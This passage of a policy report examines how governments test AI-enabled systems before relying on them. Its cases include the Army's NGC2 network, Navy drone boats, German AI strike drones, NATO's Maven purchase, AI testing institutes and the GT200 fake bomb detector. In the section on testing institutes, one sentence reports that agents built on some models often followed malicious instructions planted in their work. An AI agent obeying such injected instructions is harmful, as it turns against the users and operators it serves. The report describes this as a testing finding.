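Chiulli also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The public learned of the memo about four weeks later, when Breaking Defense obtained a copy. By then the division had held its first live-fire exercise. A photograph in the U.S. Army's *‘It’s about lethal formations’* shows a soldier preparing a shell for the exercise on September 16, 11 days after the memo.

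Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix. He thought one application still had vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's reply may be accurate, since Stone reports flaws only in other companies' applications, but it doesn't address the complaints about access and logging across the whole system. None of the replies included retest results.

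Garciga also made the fair point that the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing such problems. Chiulli found the faults when the prototype was seven weeks old and few people depended on it. Weak security is also common in much older military systems. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive enemy action and found that only six fully could. The others fell short mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. Still, user logs and access limits are basic features, and a prototype that may hold classified data needs them from the start.

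Some evidence suggests that the Army acted on the memo. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the system. During a test in the summer of 2026, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. A year earlier, Chiulli had written that the Army could not see what users were doing.

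The Army has also sped up its approvals. Joseph Welch, the official leading the programme, said in November 2025 that it could approve a new application in days rather than the usual period of nearly a year (U.S. Army, *Next Generation Command and Control*, 2025). Automated scans could explain much of the time saved. The Army could test how well the quicker checks catch flaws by planting known ones in test applications and counting how many get through.

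### What the exercises found

The division made each exercise harder than the last, firing one gun in September 2025 and three in November. For the November exercise, soldiers spent a week training an AI model to recognise the wrecked vehicles on the firing range as tanks. This was a sensible way to test whether a sighting could be passed from a drone to a gun. But because the model had trained on the same kind of wrecks it had to find, the exercise was a weak test of how well it would recognise an enemy's tanks.

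In November an artillery commander expected a software release at the end of the month to handle every fire mission the guns would need. In December the software still couldn't calculate some of those missions, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the division had met 11 of its 13 critical objectives. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said that the code had not been due until January and called the testing "massively successful".

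Anduril itself had reported that soldiers fired 26 live missions in the first exercise, and that its software worked in seconds while crews using the old system struggled. A side-by-side comparison is more useful than a demonstration of the new system alone. But even if all 26 missions went perfectly, that would rule out only failure rates above about 11%, by the statistical rule of three, and missions fired on one range in one exercise are hardly independent trials.

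The division was slower to test the network against enemy interference. The Army's own test command evaluated an exercise in January and February 2026 and found the communications links "resilient and effective", though "not stressed to the fullest capacity". It left a review of the system's vulnerabilities for later. Defense One (2026) quotes a squadron commander whose unit re-established its connection to headquarters after eliminating a simulated jammer. That shows the network recovers when jamming stops, but a unit under attack also needs to communicate while the jammer is on.

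The Army planned a much tougher test for May, in which a red team would attack the whole division's computers, network and radio signals. An earlier red team had attacked much of the same radio and satellite equipment, but not while a full division was using it. Officials promised a "full readout" of the May test. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the July announcement that NGC2 was ready to expand, did not mention the red team's findings.

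That announcement came on the last day of the biggest exercise, which lasted 10 days in the Mojave Desert and involved about 8,900 people, by Ellis's count in AFCEA. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on four days there and interviews with dozens of soldiers, reports that troops found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. They also said hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications lacked data they needed. Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Some kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets.

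No independent test office has published a verdict on NGC2. DOT&E's latest annual report has no chapter on it or on the Navy's drone boats, which is not surprising because the report covers the year to September 2025, when the Army's exercises had barely begun. GAO has examined NGC2's management rather than its performance. It found that the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but has no schedule for equipping specific units after 2027 and no estimate of the lifetime cost.

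### Trial or fielding?

The Army says that it "fielded" the prototype to the 4th Infantry Division, meaning that it gave the division the equipment and made sure the division could operate it. This report would call the exercises a trial, because the division fired its shells, though real, on its own range and no battle depended on the network. The September memo is therefore not evidence of premature fielding, but it does show why a network trial is harder to contain than a gun trial. If soldiers load real classified data into a prototype and a spy copies it, the damage lasts after the exercise ends.

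In September 2026, III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the network's transport and infrastructure layers, and its soldiers are to hand in their old network equipment, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). This is fielding, because the corps will have to rely on the new equipment for its ordinary work and for any war it is sent to.

It is harder to say whether this was premature. Hardware had overheated in the desert less than two months earlier. But the Army had already used some of the same technology, including satellite antennas, in an upgrade for three divisions and part of a fourth. Officials had also said they might drop hardware that performed badly, without naming any. The corps did not initially receive the data and application layers, where Chiulli had found most of the faults. To judge, an outsider would need to know which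 models went to Texas and what the red team had found, both of which Army leaders presumably know.

I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, was due to start receiving all four layers in October 2026, beginning with software. The evidence about cyberattack matters far more there because a war in the Pacific would probably involve an enemy with skilled hackers and jammers. A lack of money may slow the expansion. In Ceder's *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (2026), the head of the formation responsible for fielding NGC2 says the timeline depends on available resources.

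### The Navy's drone boats

Ukraine has used sea drones to neutralise much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Those boats cost about $250,000 each, and people mostly steer them remotely. The US Navy wants swarms that operate without human command, at up to a few million dollars a boat. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, describes two accidents during tests in summer 2025.

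In the first, a support boat was towing an autonomous boat built by BlackSea Technologies when the autonomous boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention. A few weeks later, in a July test off California meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, one boat stalled. While officials worked on the software glitch, another drone boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. One of the two boats was built by BlackSea and the other by its rival Saronic.

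A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside software meant to control them. This account, from one unnamed source, is the only public explanation of the causes. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

Such faults can occur even if each company's product works by itself. Suppose the onboard system treats a lost signal as an order to wait, while the control software keeps its last command and resends it when the link returns. A crew might attach a tow line to a boat that seems idle, and the boat might then obey an old order to speed up. (Nobody has said that this is what happened.) Each company could test its own software for months without finding the problem. A joint test would find it, and the first one could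 take place with the boat tied to a dock and its propeller removed.

The boats were still being tested when the accidents happened, so "premature fielding" is the wrong description here too. But the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. The boats were also taking part in exercises, including one in the Baltic in June in which a British patrol vessel practised defending itself against one of them. Reuters does not say how many units had them. The unit that bought the boats had praised a successful April demonstration of their control software as "a major step forward in advancing maritime autonomy".

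Buying many boats before the parts work together is a different risk from fielding them too early, and it costs less if the fault is in software that engineers can update. Buying early also gives crews boats to practise with. But if the onboard controls have to change, the Navy will have to refit every boat it has bought.

### The effect on Replicator

The Pentagon launched the $1 billion Replicator programme in 2023 to buy thousands of air and sea drones and the software to control them. Its quick contracts saved many months, as Schmidt and Guertin describe, but software that coordinates boats from competing companies still needs joint trials at sea.

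After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats. The unit gave no reason, and L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The timing suggests the pause was connected to the accidents but doesn't prove that L3Harris's software caused them.

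The Navy office that bought the boats also came under review after a series of setbacks, and in August 2025 it faced possible restructuring or closure. The office had problems besides the accidents. The Navy had fired its head earlier that year over a complaint that the Navy's inspector general had upheld, and Steven Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, had questioned whether some of the office's boats were worth the money. But the wider effort continued despite the accidents. Congress had just approved almost $5 billion for autonomous vessels, and the office was inviting proposals for larger ones.

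### When early use works as a test

The Army's exercises exposed faults that a laboratory would probably have missed. Soldiers had to type long passwords into an early version of the tablet software while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, and vendors redesigned the login after commanders complained. During the earlier network upgrade, the Army learned that commercial equipment needed strengthening and waterproofing for use in mud and forest.

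Large exercises also expose rarer faults. Suppose a fault affects each user once in 1,000 days on average. A trial with 50 soldiers over five days gives 250 days of use and a 22% chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − 0.999^250). If 8,900 people use the system for 10 days, the fault should appear about 89 times.

More users would not have done much to reveal the faults Chiulli's memo described. A soldier has no reason to notice that somebody without clearance can open a secret file, and without a log nobody can check afterwards whether it happened. Security staff can find these faults by examining the software before any soldier uses it. 8,900 users will also learn nothing about jamming or hacking unless someone plays the attacker. Early use therefore works best as an addition to security checks and red teams. It also depends on four conditions, which the two services met to different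 degrees.

**Use stays limited.** The Army met this condition well during the first year, when it gave the full system to only one division and enlarged the exercises step by step. It is now relaxing the limit, and a unit that hands in its old equipment can't easily go back to using it. The Navy used its boats only in tests and exercises but did not limit its purchases in the same way. A limited trial also has to protect the people nearby, which the towing test failed to do.

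**Someone records the faults.** Army testers wrote detailed reports after several exercises, and GAO could read them. Developers also received soldiers' comments directly and sometimes changed the software overnight. But the public knows about the most serious faults only because someone leaked the memo. The Navy may well have investigated its accidents thoroughly, but the public evidence consists of leaked videos and unnamed sources, so allies who want similar boats have little to learn from.

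**Someone can stop the rollout.** General Christopher LaNeve, then the Army's acting chief of staff, said the Army would "walk away" from anything that didn't live up to its advertising. The Army could drop a radio more easily than the data layer, on which all the applications depend. In June 2026, a month before the desert exercise, it chose Anduril to lead that layer as part of a 10-year contract worth up to $20 billion. DVIDS, the military's media service, says the choice followed successful trials in both divisions. Even so, the Army would have found it awkward to act on a bad result in July. Ellis, who judged the system ready, also commanded the division that had to deliver the prototype.

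Congress could provide a more independent check. In December 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported that a version of the annual defence bill would withhold half of NGC2's development money until lawmakers had enough proof that it worked. In the Navy's case, the Defense Innovation Unit paused the L3Harris contract, but the pause did not cover BlackSea's production line.

The public accounts do not show whether the Army's agreement with Anduril obliged the company to fix faults. Anduril had a strong reason to fix them quickly while it was competing with Lockheed for the larger contract, but it has less reason now. The Army still has some leverage over the companies that supply applications, because it can replace them. In October 2026 it awarded nine companies $93.6 million for new applications, according to Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*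 (2026).

The Navy's problem is harder because one company built the boat and another wrote the software that controlled it. After an accident, both companies may correctly say that their products met their specifications. The Navy needs a contract that either makes one company responsible for the combined system or withholds part of each company's payment until the boats pass a joint test.

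## Relying on combat records and other countries' tests

A government can learn about a system from others' experience, such as another country's war or an ally's tests. This is cheap, and a small country may have nothing better. But the result applies only if the buyer is getting the same version, will use it in similar conditions, and can find out how the tester got the result. Germany had trouble with all three when it bought AI-guided strike drones, even though it has its own weapons range.

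### Germany's strike drones

The drones are loitering munitions. They circle over an area, use AI to propose targets, and dive into one after a human operator approves. The first two suppliers are start-ups: Helsing, from Munich, makes the HX-2, and Stark, from Berlin, makes the Virtus. Several sets of results have reached the public:

| Place and date | Drone | Reported result | Source of the figure |
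|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, October 2025 | HX-2 | 17 hits in 17 launches | Leaks |
| Germany and Kenya, October 2025 | Virtus | No hits in 4 attempts | Leaks |
| Germany, by December 2025 | Both | Over 90% | Germany's top general |
| Ukrainian front, by early 2026 | HX-2 | 5 hits in 14 missions | German defence ministry data, leaked |
| Lithuania, June 2026 | HX-2 | 15 hits and 2 near-misses with 17 drones | Press report, confirmed by Helsing |
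| Germany, November 2026 | Both | Passed, with no numbers | Procurement office |

*Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* (Kohanets and Frolova) describes the leaked German trial as a secret comparison at the Munster training area. Days later, the Virtus missed twice more at a British Army exercise in Kenya, and batteries caught fire at both events, The Jerusalem Post reports. In an earlier Jerusalem Post article, two people said Stark risked only two of its four drones and refused to let soldiers fly them. A trial run that way can't show whether soldiers could use the weapon, even if it hits its target.

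Stark replied that the trials were experimental and that it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. Both accounts may be true, since a drone can fly well and still miss. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* notes that Helsing's first strike drone also had early problems, which the company worked through with more testing. This is a good defence of a development trial, provided the buyer also sees the later results.

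In December 2025 General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, said that both drones had hit more than 90% of the time in recent tests. Kohanets and Frolova describe a video from one trial in which the target was the size of a truck. For the Virtus alone to exceed 90% with its four October misses included, it would have needed at least 37 hits and no further misses. Breuer probably left the October attempts out. That would be reasonable if Stark had fixed the drone before the later tests, but outsiders cannot judge the figure without knowing the number of shots.

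### A contract that pays for more testing

On February 25, 2026, the budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, approved drone contracts worth €268 million each for Helsing and Stark, Defense News (2026) reports. The defence ministry had sought ceilings of €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, but lawmakers cut both to €1 billion and required the ministry to report on its spending, according to DroneXL (2026). In April they approved an initial contract of about €298 million for a third supplier, the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. Müller (2026), in *Berlin approves defence initiatives as domestic industry receives drone and frigate deals*, explains that under all three contracts the Bundeswehr orders a fixed batch, puts it through a formal qualification process, and can order more if the drones pass.

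The government can withdraw if a drone fails. It hired three makers partly in case one never reaches series production, according to Defensemirror.com Bureau's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026). "Innovation clauses" also require the makers to keep the technology up to date. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), citing German trade press, reports that the firm orders so far cover only the munitions needed for qualification, because parliament allows series purchases only after qualification. In February the press had expected the first orders to be for several thousand drones from each start-up.

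Lawmakers had contradictory reports about both drones and could not have determined which were right. The contracts let them postpone the decision until the Bundeswehr had tested the drones itself, though the early batches are expensive. The schedule is the weaker part of the arrangement. The ministry wants to equip its brigade in Lithuania from 2027, so development, testing and preparation for use partly overlap. This saves time but leaves less of it to act on a bad result, and officials have a reason to be lenient when a brigade is waiting for its drones.

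In November 2026 both drones completed live-fire tests with real warheads at the Bundeswehr's range in Meppen, though Großwald reports that the Virtus had already passed this stage in August. The drones had to hit their assigned targets reliably, according to a procurement office statement quoted in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr* (Wiegold, 2026). But the office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rate (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). Ten hits in ten shots, for example, would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. The tests also concentrated on the last part of an attack, from the approach to the explosion, so they are weaker evidence of whether the AI finds the right target.

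The overall qualification was still under way in late November. The Bundeswehr expected its first deliveries, for training and exercises, before the end of the year, according to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). Training with an unqualified drone is a trial, but giving it to the brigade for defence would be premature fielding unless other tests had already shown that it works well enough in those conditions.

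Denmark is also introducing the Virtus. hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026) reports that a reconnaissance regiment in Varde is the first Danish unit to finish operator training. Testing at Germany's range could save Denmark a lot of work, but the Danes cannot rely on a qualification that Germany has not completed. They would also need the shot-by-shot results, which the public announcement did not include.

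### What "combat proven" proves

Weapons makers like to call their products "combat proven". Helsing's website says that Ukrainian forces successfully tested its HX-2 drone at the front, and a representative called it "Ukraine-proven" in June 2026, according to UNITED24 Media. Combat use can be informative, because a test range cannot fully imitate an enemy who is trying to defeat the weapon, and even ordinary conditions at the front are difficult. A reporter for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) watched a Ukrainian crew launch an HX-2 near Pokrovsk in March 2026. The motor failed to start at the first attempt because the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. Clouds then made it hard for the pilot to navigate, and the crew had to abort the mission. On a later flight, in better weather, they hit a truck.

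But a weapon can be used in combat and still perform poorly. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a repost of a POLITICO article, reports that the German defence ministry had data on 14 HX-2 drone missions in Ukraine, five of which reached their targets. Helsing called any conclusion from these figures unreliable, because only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front.

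The company is right that 14 missions cannot give a precise hit rate. Five hits in 14 missions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%. But the sample is large enough to show that something differed from the German range. Seventeen hits in 17 launches there rule out hit rates below about 84%, and a drone with an 84% hit rate would score five or fewer hits in 14 missions less than once in 10,000 times. Either the front was harder, the drones were different, or somebody chose the missions in an unusual way. If too few drones have flown to show that the HX-2 does badly in combat, there is also too little evidence to justify a label implying that it does well.

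A second leaked document, a German ministry presentation from November 2025, reported that only 25% of the HX-2s could launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, according to Kyiv Post's summary of a Bloomberg report. Helsing denied that many drones had failed at take-off, and the ministry said its management had not approved the presentation. The 36% hit rate and the 25% launch rate can't describe the same set of attempts, because a drone that fails to launch can't hit anything. Perhaps the count of 14 missions included only drones that took off. If a regiment set up 100 drones, 25 launched and 36% of those hit, it would score nine hits. The maker could correctly report a hit rate of 36% by counting only the drones that launched, and the regiment could correctly report 9% by counting all 100.

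The sources also disagree about what caused the misses. POLITICO attributed most of them to technical faults such as unstable video. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises a German newspaper's account of a Ukrainian document, also describes mostly technical causes. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* instead blames Russian jamming for the same 36%. A buyer needs to know which is right, because a company can fix a bad video link once but has to keep adapting as jamming changes.

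The presentation also said that the drones sent to Ukraine lacked the AI components for guidance and target recognition. If that is correct, their combat record is almost no evidence of how well Helsing's AI works. DroneXL reports that the Bundeswehr has modified both drones and that neither German version has been used in combat. Stark says its system in Ukraine uses a separate reconnaissance drone to find targets, and that it is adapting the German and British versions to those armies' needs. Helsing would not discuss the differences between its customers' versions, citing confidentiality clauses. A poor result in Ukraine is therefore also weak evidence against the drones that Germany will receive.

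The best evidence that the HX-2 has improved comes from a US Army exercise in Lithuania in June 2026. InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026), summarising WELT, reports that the exercise used powerful jamming like Russia's, and that Helsing says it has thoroughly modernised the drone. The HX-2 scored 15 hits in 17 attempts, which is compatible with a true hit rate between about 64% and 99%. That is much better than the earlier figures from the front, but the crews in the exercise were not under fire.

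Even a good combat record goes out of date quickly. German makers get weekly feedback from Ukrainian forces and are developing drones that change radio frequencies to escape jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *Spiegel*. Helsing told DW that it is adapting the HX-2 to constantly changing electronic warfare. Its older HF-1 did badly at first, but after changes it hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk, a Ukrainian sergeant told DW. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Ukrainian units wanted a newer version, the HX-2 LT. Buyers considering a "combat proven" system should ask in which month and country it was used.

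**The public hears about only some failures.** The Pokrovsk crew showed DW a video of the hit on the truck, filmed by another drone. The public knows about the aborted flight because a journalist happened to be in the shelter. If a company flies 14 missions and releases only the videos of five hits, viewers don't see any failures.

Helsing told DW in January that its staff were helping at the front. Their presence speeds up repairs, but a German brigade would have to manage without them or pay to have them there. Even an accurate hit rate has to be compared with what other drones could do for the price. The planned Helsing contract worked out at about €61,500 per drone, including simulators and training equipment. That is about €172,000 per hit at five hits in 14, and about €70,000 at 15 in 17. Either would be a good price for hitting a tank, but a cheaper drone might be enough for a pickup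 truck. The sergeant, whose opinion is worth having because his unit flies the HX-2, said he would keep using it and knew of no comparable Russian model.

### Testing foreign weapons in Ukraine

Ukraine has turned this kind of experience into a service. In July 2025 Brave1, the government's defence technology organisation, opened a programme called Test in Ukraine. A foreign company sends its weapon and trains Ukrainian users online. The users then try out the weapon, and the company receives a report.

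This could be better evidence than a collection of videos, since the company need not be present and the users have no reason to overpraise a weapon they might depend on. But the report goes to the maker, and another government sees it only if the maker shares it. A company with a bad report can still say that its weapon was "tested in Ukraine". A buyer could ask for the whole report, including the number of attempts, the losses and the software version, and treat a refusal as a warning.

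Germany had more direct access to combat data. It pays for many of the drones that Helsing sends to Ukraine, and its defence ministry received the Ukrainian document that recorded the five hits in 14. Two officials told POLITICO that the ministry was taking the data into account. Most buyers have no such arrangement and read the same press reports as everyone else, along with Helsing's rebuttals. Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* reports one such rebuttal, the company's claim that Ukraine was ordering more.

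### NATO's purchase of Maven

Governments also rely on each other's approvals. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, the software that US forces use for targeting, for its operational command. NATO said that the purchase, one of the quickest in its history, took six months from when it set out the requirement, and that the command would start using the software within 30 days.

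The announcement described what Maven is for but gave no error rates or test results. Member governments may have seen more in private. If not, a small member's main evidence was that the US armed forces already used Maven and that NATO's staff had chosen it. American use shows that the software runs at scale and that experienced officers find it worth having, but it is weaker evidence of how accurate Maven will be when NATO uses it. NATO's version has to work with data from many countries and with users trained in different armies. A model that labels vehicles well in American drone footage may do worse on another member's images.

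NATO has been trying to develop AI certification and testing that its members could share. In 2021 it adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability and traceability, and in 2022 it set up a review board whose first task was to write a certification standard based on them. Its revised 2024 strategy called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. One good examination could serve all 32 countries, most of which could not afford their own. But if it covered only procedures, as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does, Estonia would not learn from it how often Maven mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher. The announcement of the Maven purchase did not mention a certificate.

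### The legal duty to review a weapon

International law limits how far a state may rely on other countries' assessments of a weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross says that a purchasing state must carry out its own review before signing the contract and cannot simply rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

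A lawyer can learn most of what matters about a rifle from its design, but much of the legal question about an AI-guided drone is how it performs. The law forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target, so the reviewer has to know how often the drone picks the wrong object, and in what weather, terrain and jamming conditions. DW reports that the HX-2 flies on by itself once the pilot has confirmed a target. A reviewer would want to know how often it switches to something else on the way, what it does if the target drives behind a school bus, and whether the pilot can still call it off. The Ukrainian pilot also said that the HX-2 can't detect whether a target has already been destroyed. A second strike on a wreck may waste a drone, but it may also kill wounded soldiers or the people helping them.

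The seller may be the only one with these figures. A state with no test range and no right to the seller's test data can review the sales brochure, but it can hardly determine from that whether the weapon is lawful in the conditions where the state expects to use it. It could still approve the weapon for narrow uses, such as attacks on armoured vehicles far from any town, and forbid all others until it knows more.

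Updates make the duty harder to meet. The Red Cross guide also covers existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. Germany's innovation clauses stop the army from receiving an obsolete drone, but a new recognition model could change which objects the drone proposes as targets, and the old review would then no longer describe the weapon. States do not have to publish their reviews, and only a minority are known to have a regular procedure for them, so outsiders can seldom check how much test data a reviewer saw.

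### Public institutes that test AI models

Buyers of chatbots and other general-purpose models can consult government institutes that test them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has published some detailed comparisons of named models. In September 2025 it gave the scores of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. A foreign ministry could use such a finding directly, as long as it remembered that the tester belongs to a government that wants American models to win. The centre also tests American companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements, but buyers often learn only what the developers choose to say about those tests.

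The UK AI Security Institute has tested many leading models, mainly for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. Its December 2025 trends report described how fast the leading models were advancing as a group, so it doesn't help buyers choose between products. The institute has probably helped buyers more by giving away Inspect, its software for running tests. An agency can use Inspect to test the exact model it is considering, but it still has to write the questions and know the right answers.

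GSA comes closest to testing AI on buyers' behalf, through USAi, but outsiders see little of the results. For example, a city or foreign government that knew only of GSA's 2025 approval of Grok would not have known about the agency's later doubts about using the model without safeguards.

None of these institutes routinely tests the finished systems that governments buy, such as a benefits assistant with its documents and instructions. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) object that the new institutes focus on future dangers from frontier models and have no mandate to examine systems already in use. They add that only two of the 11 members of the institutes' international network, Kenya and Singapore, are in the Global South.

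### Where almost nobody tests

Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published independent audits of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than 20 in ten years. They found no full audit for Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector. Galdon Clavell and Magaard have an interest in the subject because they work with Eticas, an organisation that carries out such audits. They also count strictly, leaving out, for instance, more than a dozen shorter assessments by a Chilean university. But several times as many audits would still leave most systems unexamined.

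Test results from richer countries are a poor substitute for local testing. Three studies of commercial face and speech recognition in India found that services which did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices. Even a local result may not hold at another site. Eticas used 2,874 records from one hospital to audit Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is deteriorating. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of its high-risk predictions were right for men and 39% for women. Forty hospitals and clinics used the system, and each agreed its own alert thresholds with the developer, so the figures could differ at another hospital.

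A system's headline figure may not show buyers how well it works in use. In an unpublished audit in 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a Latin American government's system that scored 3.9 million children to find those at risk. Its headline figure was 0.94 for "area under the curve", a measure of how well a model ranks cases, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The system predicted which children would enter a programme that separates them from their families, which happens to about three in 1,000. At the threshold it used, the system identified 73% of the children who entered the programme.

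If the system scores 100,000 children and raises an alert for the highest-scoring 5%, it flags 219 of the roughly 300 who will be separated from their families, along with 4,781 others. That is almost 15 times as good as choosing children at random, so a caseworker could well find it useful. But only about one alert in 23 is for a child who will be separated, which a caseworker would not guess from hearing "94% accurate". The auditors also found that the developers had chosen this event partly because it was the easiest to predict, although many abused children never enter such a programme. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds without having been trained on anyone that age.

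The ministry received the report in March 2020, but nobody released it. A neighbouring country considering a similar system could have used the 0.94 figure but not the 73% figure.

To get access, auditors usually needed the backing of somebody with power over the system's owner. The international institution that had paid for the child-welfare system prompted its audit. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered experts to examine the police's face recognition system, which was limited to searching for people on a list of fugitives. They found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. Amnesty International had no such backing when it tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, and it was refused access.

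Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that testers are scarce mainly because too few customers pay for testing. They propose that development banks and foundations, which finance many of these systems, require independent evaluation as a condition of funding. Their own record suggests this would work at modest cost. Eticas carried out 13 short assessments in Africa and Asia with the German development agency GIZ, and the developers willingly shared their data and code. Because the systems were new, many of the fixes were cheap, such as removing farmers' personal details from a Ugandan coffee dataset before its release. But a team that followed every recommendation gained no advantage in winning contracts.

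Governments could supply that advantage through their own purchases. If a health ministry paid a local university to test each system it bought, the university would have a reason to train testers and keep them. Some of the skill already exists. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires audited a system for predicting teenage pregnancy using only its published method, and found contaminated training data. The funder or ministry would also have to require publication, because the child-welfare audit had a funder, a willing ministry and full data, yet other buyers learned nothing from it for six years.

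## Small tests and contract terms within a buyer's reach

A buyer with no laboratory and no access to other governments' results can still find out whether a product works at all. The best-documented example is a fake bomb detector, the GT200, which contained no AI or electronics. It was a plastic handle with a swinging antenna, and its British maker, Global Technical, said it could detect explosives and drugs from a distance. Thai agencies bought 1,354 of them between 2005 and 2010 for more than 1.13 billion baht (about $34 million), according to Thai PBS World's *GT200*. More than half went to the army, which used them in the far south, where insurgents were planting bombs.

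### Four boxes and 20 trials

In late 2009 a car bomb that a GT200 bomb detector had failed to detect killed one person and injured dozens. The British government warned other countries in January 2010 that the device was useless, and the next month Thailand's science ministry tested it. Reuters' *THAILAND* (2010) describes a blind test in which officials put explosives in one of four boxes and an operator used the GT200 to find them. It picked the right box in four of 20 trials, while guessing would get five right on average.

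Prime Minister Abhisit Vejjajiva said the result was "no different from a random process" and stopped further purchases, but did not ban the use of GT200 devices. The armed forces kept theirs and also pointed them at people. Civil rights lawyers cited in Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2010) estimated that about 10% of arrests of suspected insurgents since 2007 were based on a GT200 reading.

The Thai army was still using most of its 757 GT200 devices in July 2012, according to press reports collected in Siam Voices' *Thai army still uses fraudulent bomb-sniffing GT200 device* (2012). The supreme commander said that tests before the purchase had found the device effective, and the defence minister recalled tests in front of army commanders.

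An experiment in Mexico shows how a demonstration could have misled them even if nobody cheated. In 2011 a judge in a drug case ordered the Mexican army, another customer, to take part in a scientific test. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) describes the test, which the two physicists ran in an empty ballroom with eight cardboard boxes. One soldier hid more than 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets in one of the boxes, and a second soldier searched for them with the GT200. When the second soldier had watched the first hide the sample, the device found it four times out of four. The physicists then sent the searcher out of the room and tossed a coin three times to choose the box. This time the device found the sample in three of 20 searches, when guessing would find it in 2.5 on average. The physicists concluded that operators tilt the device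 towards where they expect the sample to be, perhaps without knowing it.

The Mexican test took about seven hours, including lunch. Before it began, the soldiers signed a statement that the room, the boxes and the sample were suitable. They later blamed the failures on tiredness, marijuana vapour from an envelope and the lack of a trained dog. The signed statement and the four early successes made these explanations hard to believe. The Thai test led to a similar dispute. Sniffex Questions' *What happens when detectors like GT200* (2010) reprints a newspaper report that a member of the test committee suspected there were traces of explosives at the venue.

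### What 20 trials can and can't show

If a device picks the right box with probability p, the chance that it is right exactly k times in n independent trials is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Suppose the Thai army had refused to pay unless the GT200 was right in at least 10 of 20 trials. Adding up the chances for 10 to 20 correct answers shows that a guessing device (p = 0.25) would pass about 1.4% of the time. A device that is right 80% of the time would pass more than 99.9% of the time. The GT200's actual score of four is quite ordinary for guessing, which does that badly or worse about 41% of the time. An 80% device would do so less than once in 10 million tests.

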